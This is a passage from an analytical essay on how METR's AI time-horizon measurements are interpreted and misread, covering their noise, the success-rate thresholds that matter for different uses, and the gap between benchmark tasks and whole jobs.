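METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed Opus 4.6's original estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The difference between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, which is less than six months of progress to a forecaster using METR's 4.3-month doubling time. But if a government set a rule with a 16-hour threshold, the same difference would determine whether the rule applied to the model.

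*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* has a more extreme example. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI and METR's contractors are equally reliable, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of more than 800,000 years. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well as the contractors on METR's longest tasks, the horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. Yet the estimated date at which AI reaches human level moves only from early to late 2026. This definition is unusually unstable, but ErnestScribbler found a milder version of the same pattern with METR's own definition.

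Both sides can accept all these results. They differ mainly about what the number is for, since deciding whether to release or use a model today requires knowing its horizon, while planning for 2028 requires the trend. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR sided with the forecasters, describing the long-run slope and the date it implies for month-long tasks as the most important results, rather than any particular model's horizon. But METR's web page gives a horizon for each model, and those figures make headlines.

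Lee wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration in the trend was real or a statistical artefact. METR's November results make a real acceleration more likely, but they depend on estimated task lengths. Timing people on more of the long tasks would help to show whether the acceleration is real.

### A 50% success rate against dependable work

*Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time as transformative for developers who check every result and keep the good ones. The same agent would be a disaster for a company whose customers receive the output directly, because such uses need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

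The table applies METR's success curve to an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a steepness (β) of 0.8.

| Success rate | Horizon | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 hours | A cyberattack that the attacker can retry |
| 50% | 16 hours | Code that a developer checks |
| 80% | 2 hours 50 minutes | Routine work with light checking |
| 95% | 24 minutes | Output sent straight to customers |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds | Work in which any failure is very costly |

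Both ends of the table are extrapolations beyond what METR's data can support. Retrying also helps an attacker less than the 20% figure suggests, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. But the table shows why a 50% horizon could seem too reassuring to a safety official and far too optimistic to a business.

The developer, the business and the attacker can all accept METR's definition, but they need different success rates because the consequences of failure differ for each of them. They might still disagree about whether horizons at very high success rates grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, as METR expects.

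### Test tasks against whole jobs

For work that takes hours or days, this conflict is mostly about facts. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says the central question is how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to other work, such as choosing a new research direction. Naam's comparison of benchmark-based horizons with company data suggests that much of it doesn't, though part of the gap may come from whose time the companies counted.

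For longer work, the bigger problem is how to define the horizon. In its January note, METR asks what it would mean for an AI to have a three-year horizon. The AI might replace a person on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or it might have to do the whole project alone. METR's suite had no tasks that involved repeated exchanges with a person, so METR concludes that "there is no right answer". A forecaster who chooses the horizon needed to automate AI research still has to assume one.

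Lee adds that goals change during long projects and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. Employers have this difficulty with human workers too. People need to agree on how much help an AI may have and who judges the result before more data can show whether it can do a year-long job.

Economists also need to know how the tasks in a job fit together. The same agent can do most of the hours of work in a job made of separate tasks but complete few projects whose tasks depend on each other. Even with both results, a manager would need to study the work itself to know how many workers the agent would replace.

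### One general ability against separate skills

Nguyen and Fithian showed that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length, so the ratio of two models' horizons doesn't measure how much harder the tasks are. Yet Lee compares GPT-5's horizon of about three hours with GPT-2's two seconds and suggests that GPT-5 can do tasks 5,400 times "harder". Fox's policy explainer likewise calls the horizon a measure of the tasks' complexity. Both readings make it sound as if AI had a single ability that rises along one scale.

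METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which supports the idea that a common cause improves many skills together. But Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Researchers can study how closely different skills improve together by testing the same models in more fields over several years.

Lewis's objection, that no scale of general AI capability has equal steps, is about definitions. Someone could define general ability as average performance on a fixed list of tasks, but experiments can't determine which list is right.

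The distinction matters for claims about automated research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz summarised this as "capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate", and wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. The summary leaves out "well-specified". That omission matters little if AI has one general ability, but it makes the extrapolation much weaker if research judgement is a separate skill that improves more slowly.

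### METR's attempts to fix the meaning

At the start of the January note, one of the original paper's main authors says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. The Q&A on METR's time horizon page corrects other misreadings, such as the belief that a horizon is the length of time an agent can run alone.

METR's own explanations don't fully agree, however. The web page calls the horizon a measure of a task's difficulty, which fits the evaluators' reading. The January note calls it "the amount of serial human labor" that AIs can replace with a 50% success rate, which fits the economists' reading. The note also warns that people can't tell from an agent's horizon which tasks they can delegate, but an economist who treats the horizon as labour could reasonably claim to be following METR.

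Some corrections are also easy to miss. Lee found Opus 4.6's wide confidence interval by moving the cursor over the model's point on METR's chart, which isn't possible with a screenshot. METR staff tried to make up for this on social media, where David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May, METR put its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the page with the chart, where readers are more likely to see it.

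Star observed, in a passage quoted by Samuel Moore, that administrators or regulators often try to make the loose and strict versions of a boundary object equivalent. METR is attempting something similar, but only by explanation, and it can't withhold anything from a journalist who leaves out the success rate. Grinnell had more power over his collectors, who had to follow his methods if they wanted money or scientific recognition.

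Specialists have mostly followed METR's advice. Cotra used the trend but refused to take the 12-hour estimate literally, though she had joined METR by then. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of how human time relates to difficulty for an AI. Thompson interviewed METR staff and used their explanations to write about myths surrounding the chart.

Coverage for a general audience has been less careful. When the original paper came out, *The latest AI scaling graph* criticized social media posts for extending a result about software to tasks in general. A month after METR's note, Coast FM reported that AI was getting twice as good. Faisal's November headline said that AI could finish "a Week's Worth of Human Work" but still failed at judgement, and it gave no success rate. MIT Technology Review was still describing the original chart as often misinterpreted. Nobody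 seems to have surveyed readers before and after METR's corrections, so these examples can't show whether misreadings have become less common.
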